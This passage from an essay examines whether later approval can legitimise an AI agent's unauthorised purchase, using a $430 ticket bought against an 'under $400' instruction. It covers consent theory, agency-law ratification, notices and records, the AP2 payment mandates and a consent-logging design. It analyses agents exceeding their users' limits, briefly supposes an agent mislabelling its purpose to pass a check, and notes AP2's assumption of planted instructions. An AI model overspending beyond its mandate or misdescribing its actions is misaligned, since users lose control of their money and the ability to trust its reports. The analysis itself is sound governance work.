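The most serious objection concerns people who refused at the time. Chwang considers a Don Juan who has sex with women who refuse him but has good reason to believe they will feel differently afterwards. If later consent can make an act permissible, then it seems to excuse rape in such cases.

Chwang first suggests that people are imagining the woman later welcoming what happened, which would be gratitude and not consent. If she merely came not to mind, he says, then arguably Don Juan was permitted to act after all. Few readers will accept that, and Chwang doesn't rely on it. Second, he grants that Don Juan acts wrongly and explains this by a special rule for sex, under which a refusal at the time outweighs consent given at any other time. The same rule explains why it is rape to go ahead when a woman agreed yesterday and refuses today, a case that nobody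 takes to show that prior consent is worthless.

But sex doesn't seem to be the only exception. Sun replies to Chwang with a patient who needs surgery on a broken nose and clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting whether patients will like their results, does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient loves his new nose. Sun thinks the surgeon has still seriously wronged him. In another version, the patient wakes up upset, though not enough to press charges, and after a few years no longer minds. Sun takes Chwang's view to imply that the surgeon did nothing wrong, which she finds implausible.

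Chwang could extend his rule to surgery. But if a refusal at the time always outweighs later approval, that approval can count as consent only when the person hadn't refused. Sun's argument covers only bodies, so her example doesn't settle cases about tickets.

For the $430 ticket, later approval more plausibly counts as consent to the refund terms than to the price, because only the price goes against something the user had said.

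### Giving permission and dropping a complaint

Kasachkoff gives the example of theft. If someone steals an object and the owner later approves, the approval can't turn the theft into borrowing. Martin Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, agrees and argues from the purpose of rights. A patient's right to refuse treatment lets the patient control what the doctor does, and protects the patient by making it wrong for the doctor to go ahead without consent. The right would offer little protection if everyone had to wait to see whether the patient consented later. Gunderson concludes that a later yes is more like forgiveness or approval.

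Chwang's definition supports the same conclusion. He says that people who consent give up a right to demand compensation, but nobody can give up a right they don't have. A user who approves the ticket beforehand never has a claim to the extra $30, while one who replies "fine" afterwards drops a claim they have had since the agent paid. Chwang might say that a user who was always going to approve never had a claim, but then that user would have nothing to give up by replying.

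It seems better to say that later approval cancels the complaint but doesn't change the fact that the purchase was unauthorised when the agent made it. This fits how people talk, since a user can say "fine, keep the ticket, but don't do that again" without contradicting themselves. It also affects how a company should count its agent's mistakes. If an agent overspends 100 times without permission and users later approve 80 of the purchases, it has still made 100 unauthorised purchases. A company that treated later approval as permission would count only 20, and its count would fall if its users became more easy-going, even if the agent behaved no better.

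American and British criminal law recognises irrevocable consent in advance only in limited circumstances and rejects retrospective consent altogether, according to Jonathan Witmer-Rich's *It's Good to be Autonomous* (2011). The legal scholar Peter Westen had argued that two well-known theories of consent can't explain this combination.

Mill's theory that people are the best judges of their own interests would support consent given after the act, because people know most about how an act has affected them once it has happened. Feinberg's theory that each person is sovereign over their own life explains why the law ignores later consent, but it also suggests that the law should let people bind themselves in advance far more often than it does.

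Witmer-Rich thinks a theory of Joseph Raz's fits the law better. Raz holds that making one's own choices is part of living well, and that the state should protect people's ability to do so. This might count against later consent, because someone who learns of an act only when it is finished has lost the chance to choose, however much they like the result.

Later approval can still have legal effect, because private law's rules on ratification often let a principal adopt an unauthorised deal.

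### Gambling on a yes

Even if Chwang is right that a patient's later consent can make an operation permissible, a doctor who could have asked beforehand but operated in the hope of approval would still deserve blame. If the doctor guessed correctly that the patient would approve, the patient has no complaint about the operation itself, but the doctor still took an unnecessary risk of overriding the patient's wishes. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone deserves blame for a similar reason.

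This argument is useful because it doesn't depend on whether consent can be retroactive, and it applies to money as well as to bodies. Suppose an agent buys 1,000 tickets above its users' limits, and each user is 97% likely to approve. About 30 users would have refused. The agent can't predict which ones, but it could ask. If the user of the $430 ticket was awake and had a phone nearby, the agent had little excuse for guessing. Most of the blame falls on the company if it designed the agent to buy first and report later.

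The argument is weaker when asking would cause more trouble than it is likely to prevent, and it doesn't apply when the person can't be asked.

### When nobody can be asked

In emergency medicine, researchers can enrol patients who are unable to consent and ask them later, a practice known as deferred consent. For example, a trial might test a drug to stop bleeding after car crashes that works only if doctors give it quickly, when many of the patients are unconscious. Chwang lists emergency research among the things that subsequent consent might justify.

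Article 35 of the European Union's 2014 regulation on clinical trials allows researchers to enrol a patient in an emergency and seek consent afterwards, under strict conditions. The patient must have a sudden and serious condition that prevents them from consenting, and there must be no time to get consent from their legal representative. The researchers need scientific grounds to expect a direct benefit to the patient, and the trial may add only minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment. The trial must concern the patient's own condition and be possible only in emergencies. The investigator must also certify that they know of no earlier objection by the patient.

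The researchers must seek consent afterwards from the patient or their representative, without undue delay. Refusal ends the patient's participation but cannot undo a dose already given. The researchers must also tell whoever refused that they can object to the use of data already collected.

The regulation requires the patient's consent to *continue* in the trial, not to the dose already given. Conditions at the time, such as urgency and expected benefit, permitted that dose, so a later refusal doesn't mean the doctors did wrong. Deferred consent therefore supports Chwang less than it first appears to. It works as ordinary consent to what comes next, with some control over whatever people can still reverse.

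A similar approach could work for an AI agent whose user is out of reach. The table compares the trial with the $430 ticket.

| | Emergency trial | $430 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| What nobody can undo | The dose | The payment, if the airline won't refund it |
| What the person can still refuse | Further doses, blood tests and follow-up visits | Taking the flight, and any hotel or seat upgrade the agent was going to add |
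| What the person can still limit | Use of the data already collected | Further use of the passport details the agent gave to a reseller, if the reseller agrees |

Suppose the user is asleep on an overnight train and the fare will go up in ten minutes. The agent can't reach them in time, but by the trial's standard it still shouldn't buy the ticket, because there is no emergency and the $400 limit amounts to an earlier objection. If only the refund terms were in doubt, buying wouldn't go against an instruction, but the agent should still choose a refundable fare if it can find one under the limit.

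The case for buying is stronger if the user is trying to reach a dying parent and the $430 ticket is for the last seat that day. The limit was probably meant for ordinary fares, and waiting could mean the user arrives too late to see their parent. If the agent is justified in buying the ticket, it is because of the emergency and what the user had told it about the trip, so the purchase would still be justified if the user later regretted going. The agent should report the purchase as soon as it can reach the user, and ask before booking anything else.

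## How the law lets a person adopt an unauthorised act

If a user replies "fine" to the receipt for the $430 ticket, the agent still bought it without permission, but private law can give the purchase the legal effects it would have had with permission. This doctrine is called ratification. Deborah DeMott, who was the Reporter (chief drafter) of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, describes it in *Ratification* as a one-sided expression of assent by the principal to be bound by an agent's earlier unauthorised act. Tallarita (2025), in *The Logic of Ratification (from Justinian to Elon Musk)*, calls it "delegation that survives a misstep". After ratification, the principal has the same rights and duties as if the agent had been authorised from the start.

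DeMott thinks two competing principles shape the doctrine of ratification. The consent principle requires ratification to express the principal's own consent, comparable to the consent that gives an agent authority beforehand. The fairness principle limits the principal's power to bind a third party after the act, even when the principal plainly consents. Legal systems weigh the two differently, which explains many of the differences between their rules.

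Courts developed these rules for people and companies, so suppose for now that a human travel agent bought the ticket without actual or apparent authority.

### From an unauthorised purchase to a binding one

A person can ratify only an act that someone did on their behalf. Judge Ikuta (2018), in *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Servs*, applied this requirement to an unwanted text message offering Kristensen a loan. AC Referral had sent it to generate leads for a marketing company, Click Media, which passed them to LeadPile. LeadPile then sold them to three lenders. Kristensen sued Click Media, LeadPile and the lenders, arguing that they had ratified unlawful messages by accepting the benefits without looking into how AC Referral operated. The court held that LeadPile and the lenders couldn't have ratified the messages, because AC Referral wasn't their agent and had never claimed to be, and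 its staff hadn't heard of them before the lawsuit.

AC Referral was Click Media's agent, so Click Media could have ratified the messages. It escaped liability because Kristensen had no evidence that Click Media knew the messages were unlawful. A ratification made without knowledge of the material facts doesn't bind the principal, unless the principal knew it lacked those facts and ratified anyway. A court may infer this if the principal knew enough to make a reasonable person investigate but ratified without investigating. The court took an example from the Restatement, in which an agent buys a chandelier without authority. If the principal knows the chandelier came from an old building and ratifies the purchase without inspecting it, the principal takes the risk that it needs expensive rewiring. Click Media knew only that AC Referral might use text messages, and the court considered that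 form of marketing too ordinary to count as a warning.

The refund terms of the $430 ticket are surely material, so a user who saw only the price before replying "fine" might not be bound by that reply. If the receipt said "restricted fare, see conditions" and the user didn't look, their position is closer to that of the chandelier's owner. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a model instruction for federal juries in the western United States, sounds stricter because it requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of all relevant events. A jury that took those words literally might find that the chandelier's owner was not bound.

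Ratification also has to be more specific than prior authorisation. DeMott points out that a principal may authorise an agent in advance to do everything on their behalf. But an open-ended approval afterwards is ineffective. A user who tells the travel agent "whatever you did while I was away is fine" hasn't ratified the ticket purchase. If the user says "I'll keep the Lisbon ticket, and I don't care what it cost", the approval is specific enough, and the user has chosen to ratify without knowing the price.

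Under the Restatement, a person can ratify an unauthorised act without saying so, through conduct that justifies a reasonable assumption that they consent. For example, if an agent buys a ticket without authority, a user who knows what it bought and then selects a seat and checks in has probably ratified the purchase.

The user then has to accept the purchase as a whole. In most of the legal systems DeMott discusses, they can't keep the seat but reject the refund terms, or take the ticket at $400, because the airline never agreed to sell it that way. The one exception she mentions is Dutch law, which may oblige a third party to accept a partial ratification if this would reduce its loss. Adopting a contract also makes the principal answerable for how the agent obtained it. If the travel agent got the $430 fare by falsely telling the airline that the user was a student, a user who ratifies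 the purchase faces the legal consequences.

An effective ratification applies from the day of the purchase. If the airline raised its flight-change fee after the purchase but before the user's reply, the user would presumably still have the lower fee. Countries differ on how strictly they apply this rule. English law requires the principal to have had legal capacity (the ability to make binding decisions) both when the agent acted and when the principal ratified. In the United States, a principal who existed at the time of the act needs capacity only when ratifying. Someone there who recovers from a temporary incapacity can therefore adopt a good bargain that an agent made during it.

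Ratifying can also help the agent, since it normally releases the principal's claims against the agent and revives any claim the agent has to commission. This would be hard on a user who takes the flight only because the airline won't return the money. American law makes an exception for a principal who ratifies to avoid a loss. In the Restatement's illustration, an agent lends the principal's money without authority and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal can claim the money in the bankruptcy without releasing the agent. Likewise, a user who keeps a non-refundable ticket to avoid losing the fare could still demand the extra $30 from the travel agent. French and Belgian law let the principal ratify with an express reservation of rights against the agent.

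A client who freely ratifies an unauthorised settlement may owe the lawyers a fee for it. In a California case decided in January 2026, clients adopted a settlement that their lawyers had made without authority, according to the blog post *Client May Ratify An Unauthorized Settlement Unless It Was Not Truly Voluntary*. The court found that the clients were not under duress and did not need to ratify to limit a loss, and their former lawyers were able to collect a contingency fee, a share of the money they had obtained.

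### Keeping the benefit and saying nothing

Users often neither approve nor reject a purchase. In DeMott's view, a principal's silence after learning of an unauthorised act doesn't by itself indicate consent, even if the principal knows all the material facts. The circumstances must give the silence that meaning. For instance, the principal may have dealt with this seller through this agent before and have reason to know that the seller will take a failure to object as approval. Under a similar rule in the Restatement, silence can count as consent when the principal has notice that others are likely to interpret it that way.

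Keeping a benefit is stronger evidence of adoption than silence alone, but it can have other explanations. The principal may not know how the agent obtained the benefit, or may have a separate right to it. A user may also keep a non-refundable ticket because they can't return it for a refund. Leaving the ticket unused in an inbox is therefore very weak evidence of adoption, but boarding the plane is much stronger, at least as far as the airline is concerned.

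South African law is especially protective of the principal. According to DeMott, it treats conduct as ratification only if the sole reasonable interpretation is that the person intended to ratify. Suppose the user emails the airline to dispute the charge, gets no answer and flies anyway because they have to be at a wedding. An American court might find it reasonable to assume that the user had accepted the purchase. The user has a better argument under the South African test, because they may have flown only to reach the wedding while the dispute continued.

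Sometimes the third party's reliance matters more than what the principal meant. If a user's conduct reasonably leads an airline to think the user has adopted the booking, and the airline turns away another buyer as a result, an American court may use the doctrine of estoppel to stop the user from denying that they ratified it. DeMott says the line between estoppel and ratification by silence can be hard to draw. Harris, in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, describes ratification by silence as a way of imposing contracts on principals without their personal consent. If Harris is right, a court can find ratification by silence without finding that the user agreed to anything.

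Keeping a benefit can be ambiguous evidence that a person has adopted an unauthorised act, as the 2008 Colorado case *Siener v. Zeff* shows. George Siener had hired an attorney to sue another driver after a car accident. The attorney settled the claim with the driver's insurer, The Hartford, for $25,000 without telling Siener, cashed the cheque and disappeared with the money. Siener then applied, without a lawyer, to a state fund that compensates clients of dishonest attorneys, and it paid him $25,000. About a year later he hired a new attorney and revived his lawsuit. The trial court dismissed it, holding that he had ratified the settlement by accepting the fund's money.

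The appeal court reversed that decision. Chief Judge Davidson (2008), in *George J. Siener, v. Joyce Zeff*, considered three ways Siener might have ratified the settlement. He had taken the money, he had relied on the settlement to make his claim to the fund, and he hadn't asked a court to set the settlement aside. Each could amount to ratification, but only if he understood what he was doing. Neither the fund's rules nor the agreement he signed stated that accepting the fund's payment would end his claim against the driver, and he may not have known that he could repudiate the settlement.

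The evidence was mixed. Siener had told The Hartford that the settlement was unauthorised and that he intended to pursue his claims. He wrote on his application to the fund that he had never agreed to the amount. But he also acknowledged the $25,000 as "full reimbursement", kept it, and elsewhere described the stolen money as his portion of the settlement. The party alleging ratification has to prove that the principal had the necessary knowledge, and the record was too unclear to decide the question without further fact-finding. The court therefore sent the question back to the trial court without deciding whether Siener had ratified the settlement.

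It also made sure Siener couldn't collect twice. If the trial court found no ratification, he could continue his lawsuit only by putting the $25,000 into escrow, a holding account, until the case ended. If he then won $60,000, he would get the $25,000 back and The Hartford would owe him another $35,000. If he won $10,000, he would take that amount from the account and The Hartford would get the remaining $15,000.

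Under Davidson's reasoning, the principal must know what the agent did and also understand either that keeping the benefit adopts the deal or that they are free to reject it. This matters for ordinary buyers, who may assume that a charge on their card is final. A user who takes a flight because they think they have to pay for it anyway has hardly made the free choice the Colorado court had in mind. A receipt with the line "you can dispute this purchase until Friday" would make later silence, or use of a boarding pass, much better evidence of ratification.

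### What the power to wait is worth

The power to ratify a purchase is valuable to a user who isn't bound by it. DeMott compares this power with an option, a right to go through with a deal or drop it after seeing how prices have moved. Meanwhile, the seller may believe it already has a contract and pass up other buyers.

Suppose the user is certain to travel, and that by the time they decide, a seat on the same flight will cost either $600 or $300, with equal probability. The $430 ticket saves them from paying that later price. A buyer who is bound from the start has an expected gain of

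½ × $600 + ½ × $300 − $430 = $20.

A user who may adopt or disown the purchase will adopt it only if the price rises. If it falls, they disown the ticket and buy a new one for $300, so the old ticket is worth nothing to them but costs them nothing either. Their expected gain is

½ × ($600 − $430) + ½ × $0 = $85.

The $65 difference arises because the user with the option avoids the $130 loss that the bound buyer suffers half the time. The seller bears that loss instead, since it gets back a seat it can now sell for only $300. The option is worth more when prices are less predictable. If the later price were $700 or $200, the bound buyer would still expect to gain $20, but the user with the option would expect to gain $135.

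The calculation assumes that disowning the ticket returns the full $430, that the user can wait for free until the new price is known, and that the seller can neither withdraw nor force the user to decide. It also assumes that the seller can resell the seat at the new market price, and it ignores interest and risk aversion. If the fare stays at $430 and the user disowns the ticket because the trip is cancelled, the airline may resell the seat and lose nothing.

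The user also has this option only if they are not already bound. If the agent had apparent authority, the airline can enforce the contract at once. Knowingly keeping the benefit may also end the option, because it can count as ratification even if the user did not mean to speculate.

Legal systems limit the option in different ways. The table lists some of the rules as DeMott describes them, drawing on a comparative study published in 2009.

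| Legal system | Does the principal have to tell anyone? | How long can the principal wait? | Can the third party withdraw first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Until ratification would be unfair to third parties | Yes |
| England | No | A reasonable time | No |
| Germany | Yes, the agent or the third party | Two weeks, once the third party demands an answer | Yes, if it didn't know that the agent lacked authority |
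| Netherlands | Yes, the third party | The general time limit for legal claims, or a reasonable period after a demand | Not just to get a better deal elsewhere |

In Germany, an airline can remove the whole $65 by demanding an answer on the day of the purchase. If the two weeks to reply run out before the price changes, the user has to decide while the expected later price is still $450. Adopting the ticket then gives the same $20 expected gain as being bound from the start. If the user doesn't reply in time, German law treats the silence as a refusal, and they can't ratify later. An early version of the Principles of European Contract Law, a model set of rules, instead treated silence after a demand as ratification. Its drafters gave more weight to certainty and less to the principal's consent, but a later version went back to treating silence as refusal.

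Under the American rule, the third party can withdraw at any time before the principal ratifies, apparently even if it knew all along that the agent lacked authority. An airline watching fares will withdraw if the price rises to $600, so the user gains only by ratifying first. If each side is equally likely to act first, the user's expected gain falls from $85 to $42.50.

The American rule has a basis in contract law. Lindley (2025), in *Delegated Contract Formation*, argues that an unauthorised agreement isn't yet a contract, because the principal hasn't assented. The third party's assent works like an offer that stays open only for a time. The Supreme Court of Georgia (1905) quoted an older argument from Wisconsin that a contract should bind both sides or neither. English law takes the retroactive effect of ratification more literally, so a later ratification defeats the third party's earlier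 attempt to withdraw.

These protections work only if the seller discovers the problem. An airline that sees an ordinary booking has no reason to withdraw or ask whether the user wants to ratify it. American law also lets a principal ratify without telling the seller, so the seller may withdraw and then learn that the user had already ratified. Requiring the principal to tell the seller would not fully solve this. DeMott notes that a principal who has privately decided to accept the deal could delay saying so and later argue that nothing was ever binding.

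### Whether anyone can ratify what a program did

The first requirement is a problem when the travel agent is software instead of a human. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, explains that a computer program can't be a principal or an agent at common law, because it isn't a person that can hold rights and owe duties. The law treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine, even when it malfunctions unexpectedly. Kleinberger (2011) also says, in a textbook chapter, that a program can't be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary.

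If the AI agent is only a tool, no other person has acted, so the rules, read literally, leave nothing to ratify. *Kristensen* requires an actor who was an agent or claimed to be one, and the Restatement defines ratification as affirming an act "done by another". In *Kristensen* too, a program sent the text message, after AC Referral loaded phone numbers into the program. The court treated the message as AC Referral's act and asked only whose agent AC Referral was.

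A court could likewise treat the $430 ticket as the user's own purchase, made with a faulty tool, which is called direct attribution. The user would owe the money from the start, much as if they had clicked on the wrong fare, and would have no power under agency law to adopt or disown the purchase. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) argues for this approach on the ground that bots can't consent to anything and do only what their deployers program them to do. The second claim is hard to accept when an AI agent pays $430 after its user typed "under $400".

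Fairness to the seller is a better reason. The airline can't see the limit, and direct attribution spares it the $65 cost of the user's option. If the user disowned the ticket, the airline would also have nobody else to pursue. When a principal rejects a human agent's deal, the third party can usually claim against the agent. *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will*, an April 2026 note from the law firm Venable, observes that with software there is no independent legal actor to share the liability.

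One argument for applying ratification to AI agents by analogy is that most of the doctrine has little to do with the agent. A user can know the price, keep the ticket or repudiate it in time, whether a person or a program made the booking. The consent principle protects the user's choice, and the fairness principle protects the airline from waiting too long for it. Neither purpose depends on the intermediary being human. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, goes further, arguing that sufficiently sophisticated programs should be treated as legal agents so that well-developed law protects users and third parties.

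Most legal scholars haven't gone that far. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law to analyse the problems of AI agents without claiming that it governs them directly. A footnote in the paper reports an apparent consensus that AI agents aren't agents at common law, and suggests that the case for applying agency doctrines might grow stronger as they become more autonomous. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, prefer to treat the law as a list of harms to prevent and goals to meet, and to look for engineering solutions.

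Some practising lawyers expect courts to use ratification anyway. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* says the doctrine will be relevant when a principal knowingly accepts the benefits of an AI agent's unauthorised act. In India, LiveLaw's *Law Of Agency And AI Agent* suggests the same under sections 196 to 199 of the Contract Act. In its example, an AI agent buys shares without permission, and the principal finds out and benefits from them. These are predictions, and Venable says US courts haven't yet squarely decided how the traditional agency doctrines apply to AI.

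Another possibility is to treat the company that provides the AI agent as the legal agent and the software as its tool. The company is a legal person, so the requirement in *Kristensen* would be easier to meet. But an agent must agree to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and a company that merely sells software may say it never agreed to this. It may also be unclear which company to treat as the agent. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that model trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does, whereas agency law assumes a relationship between two parties.

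If courts apply ratification by analogy, the knowledge requirement will matter a great deal for companies whose agents make many purchases. The newsletter profhoffman describes a hypothetical agent that completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause requiring its company to cover certain of a supplier's losses. On Monday the company takes the goods and pays the invoices as usual. The newsletter says that the company has ratified the purchases, including terms it never saw, and that pleading ignorance would look like wilful blindness.

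Under *Kristensen*, a company that had no reason to suspect the clause wouldn't ratify it just by carrying on its ordinary business. The supplier would have a stronger case if the company had ignored warnings that the agent was accepting unusual terms, or had found the error and kept using the goods. If the company did ratify, it couldn't keep the goods and reject the clause, because ratification covers the whole transaction.

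A user who wants to keep a ticket may not need ratification. On Lindley's view, an unauthorised agreement leaves something like an open offer from the seller. Even if a court thought that software couldn't make a contract for the user and that nobody could ratify its acts, the user might still accept that offer by telling the airline they want the seat. The contract would then date from that message, not from the original purchase, so the user might have to pay any fees the airline had raised in the meantime.

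The choice between analogy and direct attribution matters most to a user who wants to get out of the purchase. If the law attributes the purchase to the user from the start, replying "fine" adds nothing to the airline's claim. The reply could still weaken the user's claim against the provider for the extra $30, so a user who plans to claim that money should say so when agreeing to keep the ticket.

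## What notices and records prove

A user who keeps the $430 ticket is more likely to have adopted the purchase if they knew the price and the refund terms. In a dispute, somebody therefore has to show what the user knew and when. Users usually learn such facts from a notice, which is a message telling them about an act. The proof that they knew usually comes from a record that the agent, the airline or a payment company keeps for later reference.

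### Notice before and after the purchase

Advance notice is a better way to collect refusals than to collect permission. An agent might send this message at two o'clock: "I'm going to buy a non-refundable ticket for $430 at three unless you tell me not to." An approval prompt would wait for an answer, but here the agent goes ahead if it hears nothing. The user can refuse before the agent spends any money, and a refusal makes their wishes clear. Silence gives permission only if the user had agreed beforehand that it would, or if the situation meets Simmons's conditions for tacit consent.

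A notice sent after a purchase comes too late to make the purchase permissible, and its value depends on what the user can still undo. Suppose the airline lets customers cancel any ticket, even a non-refundable one, free of charge within 24 hours. A notice that arrives ten minutes after a purchase on Monday gives the user almost a full day to object. By the time a weekly summary arrives on Friday, the free cancellation period has ended.

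The Monday notice also carries a risk for the user. If they read the price, refund terms and cancellation deadline, then do nothing until Tuesday evening, it starts to look like they decided to keep the ticket. Silence alone still doesn't indicate consent, but a clear notice gives the user the knowledge that ratification requires. If the notice also explains how to object, the user's silence may look like acceptance.

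Users are still better off with the notice because it gives them a chance to get the $430 back. But the company behind the agent writes the notice and may benefit when users don't reply. It has a reason to include every material fact in a message so dull that nobody answers it. If an agent makes forty small purchases a week, it could send an accurate notice for each one, and the company could later cite the lack of replies as evidence of consent.

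A fairer notice would explain what silence means, for example: "If you do nothing, the ticket stays booked. You can still claim the extra $30 from us." The user could then leave the booking in place without seeming to drop the complaint, and the company would find it hard to argue that they had dropped it, because its own notice said they could still claim.

### Telling the airline that software is acting

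An agent can also tell the airline that it is an AI agent. The airline can then decline to deal with it or ask for proof of the user's permission. If the airline knows that the agent has a spending limit and sells the ticket without asking what the limit is, it may struggle to claim later that it reasonably believed the agent had authority. The disclosure doesn't change what the user consented to, which was a fare under $400.

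Sellers often can't tell an agent from its user, for example when the agent logs in with the user's password. South (2025) warns of this in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity. South wants agents to identify themselves as separate from the user and to prove what the user has delegated to them. The proof of delegation is more useful, because the airline can't learn of a $400 limit just from knowing that the buyer is software. But a user might not want the airline to know the limit, since a seller who knows that a customer will pay $400 has less reason to offer a seat for $350.

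### What a record of the ticket should hold

South contrasts AI agents with older software, in which clicks and forms "represent a clear, auditable grant of intent". An agent's user might instead forward a long email thread with a voice message and leave the agent to work out what it may do. If the agent then buys something, a record that begins with the purchase omits the user's messages and how the agent interpreted them, which people are most likely to argue about.

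| Item | What to keep for the $430 ticket | Dispute it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user's own words, "a flight under $400", and any attachments | Whether the agent misread the request |
| Scope in force | The spending rules at the moment of purchase, and when the user set them | Whether a standing rule, such as a $450 limit, allowed the purchase |
| What the user was shown | An exact copy of the screen or message | Whether the user had a chance to learn that the fare was non-refundable |
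| Answer | "Approve", "refuse", "fine" or no reply | Whether the user agreed, and to which proposal |
| Act | The seller, flight, fare conditions and price in the agent's order | Whether the agent bought what the user had approved |
| Time | The time of each step, and which clock supplied it | Whether an approval, or an order to stop, came before the payment |
| Result | The booking reference, the charge and any error or refund | How much the user lost, and whether the agent bought two tickets |

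When a user gives an agent permission, the company has to save the scope of that permission and the screen the user saw. A settings page shows only the current rules, so if the user cut the limit from $450 to $400 after a purchase, the page won't show the limit that applied to it. A screen rebuilt from the current design could include a refund warning that the company added a month after the user agreed.

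Timestamps from different clocks can also give the wrong order of events. Suppose the user's phone logs "stop" at 14:02:05 and the airline logs the payment at 14:02:07. If the phone's clock is three seconds behind the airline's, the user pressed stop one second after the payment.

The purchase looks the same in all six versions of the ticket, but these items would distinguish most of them. The user's answer is dated before the payment if they approved the ticket, and after it if they said "fine" once it was bought. A standing rule appears under the scope in force. If the agent relied on past overruns, the record contains no permission for this ticket, and someone has to look up the earlier trips. The hardest users to distinguish are the one who read the receipt and said nothing and the one who never read it, because software can't detect whether anyone looked at a message.

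### Google's signed mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents, in September 2025. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, and that the donation was announced on 28 April 2026. The current version, 0.2, appears in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

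AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed authorisations. The seller receives a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and the companies that handle the money receive a payment mandate, which covers what it may pay. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop attackers from planting hidden instructions for an agent, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. The user therefore gives approval on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary program code instead of a language model.

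If the user is present, the airline first signs a checkout containing the ticket's details. The agent drafts the two mandates, and the trusted surface displays them. The user confirms their identity, perhaps with a fingerprint, and approves the mandates. Both mandates contain a hash of the airline's checkout, which is a short code computed from its contents. Changing the contents would change the hash, so nobody can substitute another ticket afterwards. The user's wallet, or another company holding the card details, checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token. The airline checks the checkout mandate against the ticket it offered, and the airline and its payment processor return signed receipts.

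If the user will be away, the agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants, and the user instead approves "open" mandates that set conditions such as a maximum price and a list of acceptable sellers. The open mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them. When the agent finds a ticket, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The airline and the wallet then check the purchase against the user's conditions.

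| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | This ticket at this price | Conditions that a ticket must meet |
| Whose key signs the final purchase | The user's, or that of the company providing the agent | The agent's |
| What happens to the $430 ticket | The purchase can go ahead if the user approves it | The wallet must reject it if the mandate sets a $400 maximum |
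| What the record can show later | Approval of this purchase | Approval of the conditions, and whether the purchase met them |

The price limit is part of the payment mandate, so the airline does not need to see it unless it also handles the payment. This largely avoids revealing to a seller how much the user would pay.

The signatures are good evidence that nobody changed the mandates after approval. Whether they also prove who gave the approval depends on whose key signed them. In one arrangement, the user has a credential from an outside issuer. In the other, the company that provides the agent obtains the user's consent and signs with its own key. That may satisfy an airline that trusts the company, but if the user and the company disagree about whether the user approved anything, the signature proves only that the company claimed the user did.

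A signature is also weaker evidence of what the user saw. In AP2's documentation, an example checkout for a pair of trainers includes a 30-day returns policy. An example confirmation screen for a pet rabbit lists the name, quantity, price and total, but nothing about returns. If an airline put its refund terms in the checkout and the screen left them out, the user would have approved a hash of terms they had never seen.

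Ambiguous instructions are the larger gap. The agent drafts the mandates after working out what the user wants, and the protocol doesn't specify how it should do so. Suppose the user says "under $400", and the agent proposes a maximum of $450 because the user has accepted overruns before. If the user approves without noticing the higher limit, a $430 ticket passes every check. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, states that enforcing a mandate's limits doesn't assume they faithfully represent the user's intent. The mandates' standard fields don't include the user's original words, so anyone comparing those words with the mandate also needs the chat log.

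A correct spending limit can still leave the request unclear. A $390 fare with a $60 bag fee at the airport satisfies a $400 maximum, even if the user meant the limit to cover the bag. The standard conditions also work better for shoes than for flights, because they identify acceptable items by something like a stock number. An agent asked for "a flight to Lisbon" would have to list every suitable ticket or leave that condition out. Without it, a $390 ticket to Porto from the same airline could satisfy the mandate.

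None of the standard conditions covers refunds. Developers can add their own, but a seller's software must treat any condition it doesn't recognise as unmet. A "refundable only" condition would therefore block purchases from airlines whose software didn't support it, though the airline could ask the user to come back and approve the ticket directly. This is inconvenient, but such a system should block a purchase when it can't check a condition.

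A card network has its own rules on who pays in a dispute, and could compare the complaint with the signed mandate. The documentation does not specify how long companies must keep the mandates or how anyone retrieves them. It describes notifying the user of autonomous purchases as important, but sets no rule about when the notice must arrive or what it must contain. The signed receipts go back to the agent and the payment companies. An absent user could therefore first learn of a ticket purchase from a card statement, even if there is excellent evidence of it.

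### Whether the agent kept to the seller's terms

Agents also accept terms from the services they use. A company that supplies fare data, for example, might forbid agents to store it after a search. In *Anumati*, Kadaboina (2026) proposes a way to record whether an agent follows such terms. He had earlier built a system for a consumer technology company that logged which version of its terms each customer had accepted. The median customer spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. The log proved that customers had accepted the terms, but not that they had understood or followed them.

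Kadaboina calls that kind of evidence "proof of acceptance" and wants agents to produce "proof of adherence". The service publishes its terms as numbered clauses that software can read. The agent then makes a consent record, with an entry for each clause stating whether the agent understood it and whether the agent disputes it. The service blocks the functions governed by any disputed clause. Before each action, the agent adds an entry with the relevant clause, its decision and its reasons. Each entry links to the previous one, which makes gaps easier to spot. A change to the terms, or to the agent's model or tools, requires fresh consent.

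His evidence mostly concerns whether the design is consistent and practical. He checked nine properties of a formal model, including that no call to the service happens without a consent record, and found no violations. The check covered a small number of changes and actions, so it isn't a general proof. The accompanying software has 35 unit tests, and checking a chain of 20 consent records took about 0.4 milliseconds. That time excludes network delays, and the software doesn't yet check signatures.

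He also built a demonstration with two agents. A marketing agent accepted a data service's ban on profiling customers' behaviour, then made two requests. The system blocked the one labelled as profiling and allowed the one labelled as statistical analysis. The demonstration shows that the parts work together when the agent describes its purpose accurately, but it doesn't test an agent that labels profiling as statistical analysis.

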